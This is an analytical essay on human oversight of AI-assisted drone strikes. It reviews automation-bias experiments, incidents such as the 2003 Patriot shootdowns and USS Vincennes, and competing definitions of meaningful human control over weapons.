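Recent trials used much smaller groups than the DARPA exercise. In a live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, one operator used three drones to hit three targets at the same time, according to the maker's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). iHLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together* describes what appears to be the same test and reports that the operator picked the targets on a screen, then left the attack to onboard software. The test shows that one person can start three attacks together, but not that the same person could have spotted a mistake in one of them while the other two drones were closing in.

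Australian, US and British soldiers launched up to six drones at a time over Salisbury Plain in 2026, up from two in earlier exercises. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes drones that divided up an area, scanned it and sent images back to the operator's device. It gives no figures for workload or mistaken confirmations. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes current swarms as one operator controlling several platforms and says they have not been used on a meaningful scale on the battlefield in Ukraine.

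### When the crew can wait

The 14 seconds apply to a drone that keeps flying at its target. If the drone circles at a distance instead, its crew can watch until the battery runs low, the enemy threatens the drone or the target leaves. Five minutes of circling gives a reviewer more than twenty times as long. A roadside ground sensor may allow even longer, since its alert doesn't mean a weapon is already on its way.

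Crews sometimes have good reasons to hurry anyway. Andreasen points out that a vehicle can reach cover or drive out of range while a report passes between headquarters, and a howitzer may be about to fire. In these cases the commander can choose whether to wait, weighing the consequences of losing the target against the risk of hitting the wrong one, whereas the reviewer of a fast attack cannot wait. This difference also matters legally, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. A crew that could have watched for another five minutes without giving up much will find it harder to argue that it had no time to check.

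Faster networks save minutes that commanders can use either to attack sooner or to give people more time to check the target. With DELTA, a reconnaissance crew can keep watching a vehicle while an analyst refines the identification and a strike crew works out whether it can reach the target. Andreasen wants exercises to measure the time from detection to a *correct* decision, which would discourage crews from gaining speed by checking less. With a loitering munition, a weapon that can circle before it attacks, the crew has to finish the slow checks before the dive, because after that it has only seconds.

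## Automation bias in targeting: experiments and incidents

A reviewer with 14 seconds and a fairly clear picture may still approve a strike on a tractor because the software has labelled it a howitzer. Psychologists call this automation bias. People who want human oversight usually expect the reviewer to catch the software's mistakes, but a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the label will catch few.

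### What counts as automation bias

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to "over-rely on automation" and describes two resulting errors. People commit errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, as with the tractor, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the automation gave no alert.

Omission errors are easy to overlook in targeting. A crew that waits for the software to draw boxes may miss a camouflaged howitzer. It may also miss two people beside a truck because the software boxed only the truck. This can happen even when the software works as designed, since a detector trained only on vehicles will not mark people.

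The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. It can be just as deadly. If the software correctly labels a vehicle as a civilian car and the crew overrules it, the crew may kill the family inside. Kahn and colleagues sort decisions about a machine's advice into four outcomes:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
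| Operator rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants, so one wrong strike does not prove that the operator was biased. Suppose a detector's labels are right 95 times in 100 on one stretch of front, while a crew judging the same blurred images by eye is right 80 times. If the crew has nothing else to go on, it does better by following the label every time, though it will still be wrong five times in 100. Its trust is justified as long as the 95 per cent figure is accurate, but crews rarely know the detector's accuracy, which can drop when the first snow falls.

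Complacency is a lapse of attention in which an operator stops checking a system because it has worked well so far. It often leads to automation bias, but either can occur without the other. A complacent operator makes no mistake as long as the software is right, and an operator who studies the picture closely may still see a gun barrel because the software's label led them to expect one.

### Giving way to random advice

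Much of this research began with aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, is a standard reference for both errors. In a simulated flight task, people with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it failed to report and followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without an aid did better at monitoring. In 2004 Mary Cummings studied automation bias in time-critical military systems such as missile control.

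In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied automation bias in simulated drone strikes. At each of 12 destinations, participants saw eight aerial images in about five seconds, each marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible. The researchers had programmed it to disagree at random half the time, regardless of who was right.

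The 135 university students in the first experiment were right 72 per cent of the time before they heard the robot's advice, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. Among 423 people recruited online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Because the advice was random, a student who switched to the robot's answer went, on average, from a 72 per cent chance of being right to a 28 per cent chance.

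Giving way may not have been unreasonable. The researchers never told participants whose answer was right, their own or the robot's, and participants knew that their memory was shaky. In the first experiment, those who changed their answer had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it. Someone who half remembers a symbol, and thinks a partner saw it clearly, has good reason to reconsider. The mistake was to believe without evidence that the robot was competent. Participants who thought it more intelligent gave way more often, and the online group rated it better at the task than themselves. A drone crew that hasn't been told how often its detector errs is in much the same position.

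The robot's humanlike appearance and speech made little difference. People changed their answer in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. A label on a drone's video is much more like the text box than the humanoid.

Participants changed their answer from "enemy" to "civilian" more readily than from "civilian" to "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be less likely to follow bad advice to harm someone than bad advice to hold back. This is mildly reassuring for civilians, but students who are reluctant to simulate killing may be a poor guide to how a crew would behave when its own side is under fire.

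### How future officers compare with the public

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to military identification. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They then classified ten partly hidden planes, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

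Participants changed 23 per cent of the answers on which they received advice, and changed more in the harder rounds. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. A short introductory course might therefore leave a crew more trusting of AI than no course at all, although the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

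These figures count both participants who corrected a mistake after good advice and those who abandoned a right answer after bad advice, so a changed answer is not necessarily an error.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring errors by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the visible features, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent.

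Those percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice, because they also count trials in which the AI was right. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. By both measures, cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

Training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice planes correctly and the public 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets were also volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also more sceptical of AI, with more disagreeing than agreeing that it is on balance more accurate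 than humans. The opposite was true of the public.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. It would be if the description predicted accuracy, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. A crew could react the same way to a maker's claim of extensive testing, even if the system was tested in summer and the crew is flying over snow.

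The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to use. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent. Taken literally, that would mean both groups rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, because only about half the advice was correct. More likely, the count includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in a first answer. The experiment also could not test errors of omission.

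### When the label arrives with the picture

Participants in these drone and aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they received any advice. Drone crews often see the box that the software draws around an object before they notice the object itself, so they have no initial answer of their own to stick to.

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* by Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), seventeen volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the view from a simulated drone flying 25 metres above the ground in poor visibility. When an object came into view, a frame appeared around it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if it did not. The volunteers had 2.5 seconds to press a button. The researchers had told them that the AI was imperfect and that they should make the final judgement themselves.

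| AI's cue | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 87% | 50% |
| Delayed | 90% | 61% |

Baker and colleagues argue that the delay gave people time to form their own view, so a wrong cue made them hesitate instead of complying. The immediate AI was also less accurate, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of timing. Even so, participants apparently relied on it more, the opposite of what one would expect from its lower accuracy. With 17 participants, the size of the difference is uncertain.

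In an earlier experiment with a similar task, reported in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, the same group (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell to 43.5 per cent when the AI was wrong and visibility was poor. Even when people reported very high confidence, they were right only about 58 per cent of the time. A rule allowing operators to approve only what they felt sure of would therefore have let many of these mistakes through.

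More reviewers would not have helped either. In a simulation that combined individual answers, a majority vote of eight people was right 42.6 per cent of the time. Voting improves on individual judgement only if each voter is right more often than wrong. The majority of three independent reviewers is right about 95 per cent of the time if each is right 87 per cent of the time, but only about 40 per cent of the time if each is right 43.5 per cent of the time. Reviewers who see the same misleading frame are also likely to make the same mistake, so their judgements are not independent.

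Both papers argue for a safeguard that reads operators' brain signals. Accuracy fell furthest in conditions that the researchers designed to mislead people, so those results don't show how far it usually falls.

### What familiarity and good software do

Soldiers may use the same system for months, whereas most experiments last less than an hour. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot adviser or a human one for three months in simulated command exercises. In a fictional war, the cadets then chose among five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. They chose once alone and again after the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians.

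About half of the cadets changed their choice, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

The dilemma had no agreed right answer, so the experiment did not measure automation bias. But it suggests that some apparent deference to machines is deference to advice of any kind. The small difference between the effects of AI and human advisers on the West Point cadets is consistent with this. A strike crew might accept a wrong identification from a trusted reconnaissance unit as readily as one from software.

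Reviewers can become worse at catching mistakes as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found more automation-bias errors when people used consistently accurate aids than when the accuracy varied. Suppose a detector mislabels 100 of every 1,000 objects and reviewers catch 70 of the mistakes, leaving 30. An improved version mislabels only 20, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 4, leaving 16. The improved version is safer overall, even though reviewers catch 20% of its mistakes, down from 70%.

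Where real targets are rare, the same detector could have the opposite effect. A crew that has seen eleven of every twelve alerts turn out false will probably start to dismiss them, including the occasional correct one. If the crew flies over a trench line the next day, where targets are more common, it may still distrust the detector even though most of its alerts are now correct.

People may keep making an AI's errors after it is switched off. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants who had worked with a biased AI made its errors just as often after the researchers removed it. They also extended the bias to evenly balanced cases. The task did not involve weapons, but a pilot who has spent months looking at wrongly labelled tractors could plausibly repeat the mistake when flying without AI.

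### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the crew believed that its own battery was under attack.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. Automated tracking and identification friend or foe, the system meant to recognize friendly aircraft, both failed. An error in an automated decision aid started the sequence, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for that error to lead to a launch.

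The crews had about 15 seconds to veto a launch, almost the same as the reviewer in the drone example. But they had less to look at, because a radar track does not show the shape of an aircraft. In that time, they could do little more than decide whether the system was usually right.

False alarms were likely because allied aircraft were flying constantly and Iraq launched few missiles. The crews faced the same problem as a drone crew searching a town far behind the front, where there are few real targets among many other objects. A crew trained to expect a heavy missile attack would have overestimated the chance that an alert was real.

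Automation bias is probably not the best name for what happened. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's standing procedures instruct operators to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased individual. The Patriot cases fit that description at least partly. When an army makes automatic operation the default and leaves operators 15 seconds for a veto, those choices determine the outcome in most cases. A more sceptical operator might have stopped one of the launches, but the next crew would have had the same settings and time limit.

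### USS Vincennes and correct data

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified it as a civilian flight. The crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled the system. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

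Humans were fully in the loop on the Vincennes, with the authority to hold fire and information that should have led them to do so. They made the mistake themselves, so giving them a larger role would not have saved the airliner.

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do, but aversion implies that people distrust a machine's answer, and the crew may not have distrusted theirs. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and a crew that expected an air attack may have misread the display without ever forming an opinion about its reliability. Teaching a crew to trust its system more will not help people who already believe that the system shows an attacker. They would need a display that makes a climbing aircraft hard to mistake for a diving one.

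An instruction to trust the system might have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed the opposite instruction. Both crews thought they had seconds to defend themselves, so holding fire seemed as dangerous as firing. A drone reviewer is usually safer, because a truck on the screen cannot normally hurt them. If they wrongly refuse a strike, the only loss is often a missed target and perhaps a drone. It is therefore reasonable to ask reviewers to refuse when in doubt, but this helps only if they feel some doubt.

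### Lavender and brief checks without jamming

Reviews can be hasty for reasons other than a failing radio link. During the war in Gaza, Israel has used a system called Lavender to search large databases for suspected combatants and recommend them as targets. Press reports in 2024 claimed that officers had only seconds to check each recommendation. Lavender draws on stored intelligence, so no weapon was already heading for its target while officers checked a name. If the reports are accurate, the hurry came from the number of targets and commanders' expectations, and officers could have taken longer.

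The Israeli army denied using AI to identify people as militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of seconds-long checks are probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the controversial results to the confidence level that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote and call the controversy beyond the scope of their paper, so it is more an informed opinion than a finding.

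The press accounts attribute the problem to officers who skimped on individual cases. The other account attributes it largely to an earlier decision by commanders about how sure the system had to be before flagging someone, much as developers choose the alert threshold for a drone's detector. The explanations could both be true, because a low threshold also gives reviewers more names to check and less time for each. The public evidence does not establish how long a typical check took.

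Even the disputed version of the case is relevant to drones. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable or an aircraft that can circle gives a reviewer more time, but a headquarters can use that time to demand more approvals per hour instead of more careful review.

### How far the experiments apply to drone crews

The participants in these experiments were students, online volunteers, members of the public and cadets, not serving drone crews, and no lives depended on their decisions. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want others to repeat it with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears "no resemblance" to real military procedures for detecting threats.

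Some features of the experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Few armies would field software that gives random advice, and a crew that uses a bad detector every day might notice its errors. Pilots see whether their drones hit or miss, whereas participants in the simulated strikes never learned the outcome. The experienced Ukrainian pilots who decline terminal guidance do not trust it blindly, although a slipping tracker is much easier to notice than a wrong label on a truck that has just been destroyed. Horowitz and Kahn also mention research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose.

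Other features of the experiments probably helped participants perform better than they would at the front. Participants were safe and did one task at a time. The cadets could check the advice against a printed guide to wing and tail shapes, but no such guide exists for telling a soldier's pickup from a farmer's. A pilot may have to judge the target while flying, which Baker and colleagues say could either strengthen or weaken the effect of AI errors.

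The cadets' 8 per cent and the 58 per cent of Holbrook's students therefore cannot be used to predict behaviour on the battlefield, such as how many wrong labels a Ukrainian crew would accept. The conditions under which people defer are a better guide, because they recur across tasks. People deferred more when they were less sure of their own answer, and they changed more answers when the planes were harder to identify.

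Onboard systems are most useful when the picture is poor and the link is failing. If the vehicle is eight pixels wide and the picture is breaking up, the crew has almost no evidence of its own for checking the software's label. The crew will therefore be most inclined to accept the label when the poor picture also makes the label less reliable. A wrong label may do little harm when the drone is close, the light is good and the link is holding, because the crew can see for itself that a supposed howitzer is a combine harvester.

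## What meaningful human control requires

A pilot who approves a drone strike on a truck that is eight pixels wide on screen is in the loop, because the drone would not have attacked without that approval. Since 2013, people who want a stricter standard, one that such an approval could fail, have usually called it meaningful human control. They agree that a human presence is not enough, but disagree about how much a person must know, at what stage, and whether that person has to be the one who approves the strike.

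### From human control to meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. The British government had just assured Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. The ministry could have taken that step and still claimed to have kept the promise, because a person would have chosen the area and the type of target. Article 36 argued that making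 those choices is not sufficient control by itself.

The group asked for meaningful human control over *individual attacks*, with at least three elements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting this object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place.
- Action: a human operator starts the attack with a positive act.
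- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

A detector's bounding box meets the first requirement poorly because it gives a score but no reason for the label. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when an autonomous system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the effects. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

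UNIDIR's *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which made it unclear what humans were supposed to control. The omission matters because an off switch may give someone control over a weapon system without any say in a particular attack. The vagueness may have helped the phrase to spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, call it a watchword across the spectrum of opinion, while Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that it still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of existing IHL.

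### How much the operator must know

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on military robots, set a very demanding standard in May 2014. A commander or operator must be fully aware of the situation in the target area and able to react to anything that has changed since the attack was planned. They must be actively thinking about the attack, with enough time to consider the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm might follow. They must also be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

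Horowitz and Scharre (2015) object in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that hardly any weapon in history would meet strict requirements for such control. Soldiers with catapults had no full view of the target area, and nobody can call back a stone from a sling. Horowitz and Scharre consider a fighter pilot to be in control even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft that only sensors and computers can detect. They contrast the pilot with a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on, which they do not consider meaningful control.

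What separates the two is that the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether this attack is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre derive three components from such cases:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
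3. Proper design, testing and training ensure effective control over the weapon's use.

This account therefore requires a conscious decision and adequate information at the moment of attack, though some of that information may come from other people. It does not require a way to recall the weapon.

The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* objects that requiring attackers to have information about the target and the weapon's effects adds nothing, because they already have a legal duty to gather it. Whether this overlap is a defect depends on the purpose of the concept. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two schools. One treats meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with existing law, so some repetition is harmless. The other treats it as an additional rule, under which an attack that satisfied distinction and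 proportionality would still be illegal if no human controlled it.

### Control beyond the operator

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a theory from the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that he should go outside to help a stranger, but cannot make himself do it, fails the first test. The paper applies both tests to whole systems of people, software and procedures, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

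*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts around it. If children were near the target, the system would have to detect them and behave differently. A system can fail this requirement even if it has been right so far. In one example, a classifier successfully told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A detector that recognised army trucks by the mud around them would fail in the same way.

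*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects. Nobody meets both requirements if, for example, the programmers know the software's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the software.

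Neither condition requires a human to approve each attack, and a system may fail to meet both even if a human does. The conditions also leave many details unspecified, including how reliably a system has to respond. Calvert (2025) found that the philosophical concept still lacked sufficiently explicit guidelines for applying it.

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who studied military targeting, thinks the debate focuses too narrowly on the operator. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that does not represent the committee's position, she describes an F-16 pilot's mission to bomb a military compound on an overcast night. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, recommended weapons and the points to hit. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted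 the target. The pilot flies within range, a computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb steers itself to the coordinates using satellite guidance. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

To an observer in the cockpit, the pilot would look much like the person in the light-bulb room, who presses a button whenever the light comes on. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across many people and phases, so the question should be how the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. Her 2019 article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. On her view, what the pilot must do at the moment of release depends on what others have already done. This works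 well for a target like the compound in her example, which stays in place between approval and attack, but less well for a truck, which may drive away or pick up passengers.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, translate the idea into practical measures. Their report is a joint project of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC. They start from the problem that something in the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the user does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They recommend a combination of three kinds of control:

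- Limits on the weapon restrict its targets, tasks, area, operating time and effects, and provide for deactivation and fail-safes.
- Control of the environment means, for instance, using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- Human–machine interaction lets the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

They argue that users legally need "reasonable certainty" about an attack's effects and the ability to limit those effects as international humanitarian law requires. The stricter the first two kinds of control are, the less a supervisor should have to do at the moment of attack.

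### Control, judgment and involvement

Governments have often preferred other terms to "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss these weapons, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

| Phrase | What it asks of a person at the moment of attack |
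|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over individual attacks | An informed, deliberate act that starts this attack |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Perhaps nothing, if someone judged enough beforehand |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | It depends on the context, but judgement alone is not enough |

Judgment happens in a person's head, while control implies that the person can affect the outcome. A commander who studies a target carefully and then launches a drone with no radio link has exercised judgment, but it is much less clear that the commander still controls the attack when a bus pulls up. In a passage that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, UNIDIR considered "judgment" the more passive word.

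The American phrase also refers to the use of force in general, so it does not clearly require a separate decision for each attack. Horowitz and Scharre list the measures that the directive attaches to it, including realistic testing, understandable displays, procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits and training. Most of these take effect before any attack. According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, British policy rejects weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is an even weaker word, since it clearly covers the person pressing a button in the light-bulb room.

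The phrases can also mean nearly the same thing. Article 36 accepted "appropriate" and "human judgement" as alternative terms for the same or a similar concept, and Boulanin and colleagues think that all the variants express a wish to keep a human element in the use of force. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a writer who helped develop the concept argues that it never required physical control over the weapon. The writer treats human control as all the structures that people create to manage war, a view close to the American position.

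According to Liu and Xu, the United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. But "appropriate" is no easier to measure, and neither word settles two more important questions: whether each attack needs its own human decision, and whether the person who makes it must be able to change what happens.

### The argument that approval at the edge is nominal

Nobody in this debate defends the light-bulb room. The argument that approvals of onboard targeting recommendations often resemble it has three premises and a conclusion:

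1. A person controls an attack only if they could refuse it if it were wrong.
2. A real ability to refuse requires information about the target and its surroundings, time to use that information, an understanding of how the software errs, and the authority to say no.
3. Jamming, distance and speed often remove at least one of these.
4. Approval in such conditions is therefore often nominal. A person gives it, but would have approved a wrong attack almost as readily.

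The first premise is about refusing an attack before it starts, not recalling a weapon already used. An archer cannot recall an arrow but can choose not to shoot it, so the premise does not rule out bows, and the objection to ICRAC's standard does not apply to it.

Suppose an operator studies a clear picture of an ammunition truck, rightly approves the strike and never learns that the "refuse" button was broken. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the operator can still be responsible for the strike, because responsibility depends on whether the process that actually led to it responds to reasons, even if the operator could not have prevented it. Requiring that the operator could have prevented the strike is therefore too strong as a test of responsibility. The button still needs to work, though, so that operators can protect people near the next truck by refusing a strike.

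The premise also assumes that the refusal has to come from a person. Software could in principle satisfy the tracking condition if it reliably broke off an attack when it detected a red cross, as its designers and commanders intended. Current detectors' test results give little reason to rely on them for this.

The four requirements can partly replace one another. The F-16 pilot needs little time because other people have done the checking, and a reviewer who clearly sees a combine harvester needs almost no understanding of the software. When the picture is poor, the reviewer needs that understanding to decide how far to trust the label. A crew that doesn't know how often its detector gives false alarms has little basis for that decision. Authority can also be nominal, for instance if a pilot may refuse a strike but has to justify every refusal to an impatient commander.

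Even meeting all four conditions may not be enough. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment had several seconds, a printed guide and the freedom to keep their own answers, but they still followed some of the AI's wrong advice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person in a position to intervene may lack the psychological capacity to respond appropriately, or may not understand what the system can do.

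The third premise is a factual claim, and it is hard to say how often it holds. Operators have little time when a fast drone finds a target in mid-flight, they lose information when the picture breaks up, and they cannot use their authority to refuse when the link is lost. But a fibre-optic cable can prevent the last two problems, and a circling drone allows minutes of review. Human operators in Ukraine probably still choose most targets, and a crew that has found a vehicle itself and watched it for ten minutes is doing more than confirming a label. There are no public figures on how many strikes begin with an alert that the crew first sees during the final approach. The premise is convincing for those strikes, but much less so for onboard AI in general.

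The main reply to that conclusion is that humans can exercise control through planning and limits. *NATO's targeting process* (Roorda, 2015) argues that commanders who follow the alliance's targeting procedures can keep enough control over an autonomous weapon even if no human takes part in the attack stage. They would use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and would be responsible if they used it elsewhere. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, insists that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

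Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from far away or well in advance. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander also has to understand the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using one, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over. A commander may be formally required to consider all this and still be unable to.

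Roorda's reply shows that an attack can be under human control even if the final approval is nominal. If the limits confine a drone to howitzers in an empty field, they protect civilians even if nobody checks the final image. But if the software may attack vehicles on a road that civilians also use, the person giving final approval has to catch the mistakes that the limits allow, which a nominal approval won't do.

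### Three operators

The accounts lead to different verdicts on three invented operators.

Marta's drone has just found a truck on a road near a village. She has 14 seconds of clear live video. She can see crates in the back of the truck and can cancel the attack until the link fails. Nobody assessed the truck or the road beforehand.

Ivan receives one sharp image of a howitzer beside a farmhouse, taken a minute ago. Analysts established the day before that the house was empty, and a commander approved the target. After Ivan confirms the target, he cannot see or stop the drone.

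Lesia gets six alerts a minute from a group of drones, so she has about ten seconds for each. She confirms nearly all of them, and every confirmation starts an attack.

| Account | Marta | Ivan | Lesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes if she knows enough about the area and the warhead | Probably passes | Fails, because each attack needs more thought |
| ICRAC | Fails for lack of time to deliberate | Fails, because he cannot see changes or abort | Fails for lack of time to deliberate |
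| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if she can judge whether the attack is lawful | Probably passes | Fails if she confirms by reflex |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if she would notice what matters and someone understands the software | Doubtful if people might return to the farmhouse | Probably fails, because wrong alerts rarely change the outcome |
| Ekelhof | Nearly all the control rests with her | Analysts and the commander share the control | Depends on what others decided first |
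| Boulanin and colleagues | Good supervision, weak limits | Good limits, no supervision | Limits have to do nearly all the work |

If control means being able to react in the last seconds, Marta has more of it than Ivan, because she can still call off the attack when a bus appears. If control is a property of the whole process, Ivan's attack looks better, because people had a day to find out who lived in the farmhouse, while Marta has to guess who is in the village. Which arrangement is safer depends on the target. A howitzer will probably still be there when Ivan's drone arrives, but a truck could drive off within a minute of being photographed, and then Marta's live video would be more useful than the analysts' work.

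Lesia's confirmations alone would not be enough under any of the accounts, but the remedies differ. A headquarters that followed Article 36 would have to send her fewer alerts, because every attack needs its own informed decision. If it followed Boulanin and colleagues, it could consider leaving her workload as it is and restricting the drones to an area without civilians.

Even Article 36's rule can be evaded in some cases, because an attack may include several objects. A commander could describe a dozen strikes along one road as a single attack and approve them together. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether control has to apply to individual attacks.

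### Air defence as a precedent

Horowitz and Scharre derive their standard largely from weapons that armies already use without controversy. Bode and Watts (2021) give a reason to distrust that method in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems and several notorious failures, including the 1988 shooting-down of the Iranian airliner. They argue, in Bode's summary, that decades of developing, testing and using automated air defences have gradually diminished meaningful human control in specific situations. They also warn that these systems set precedents for what counts as such control. If governments accept the Patriot crews' 15-second veto as meaningful, a drone maker can make the same claim for Marta's 14 seconds.

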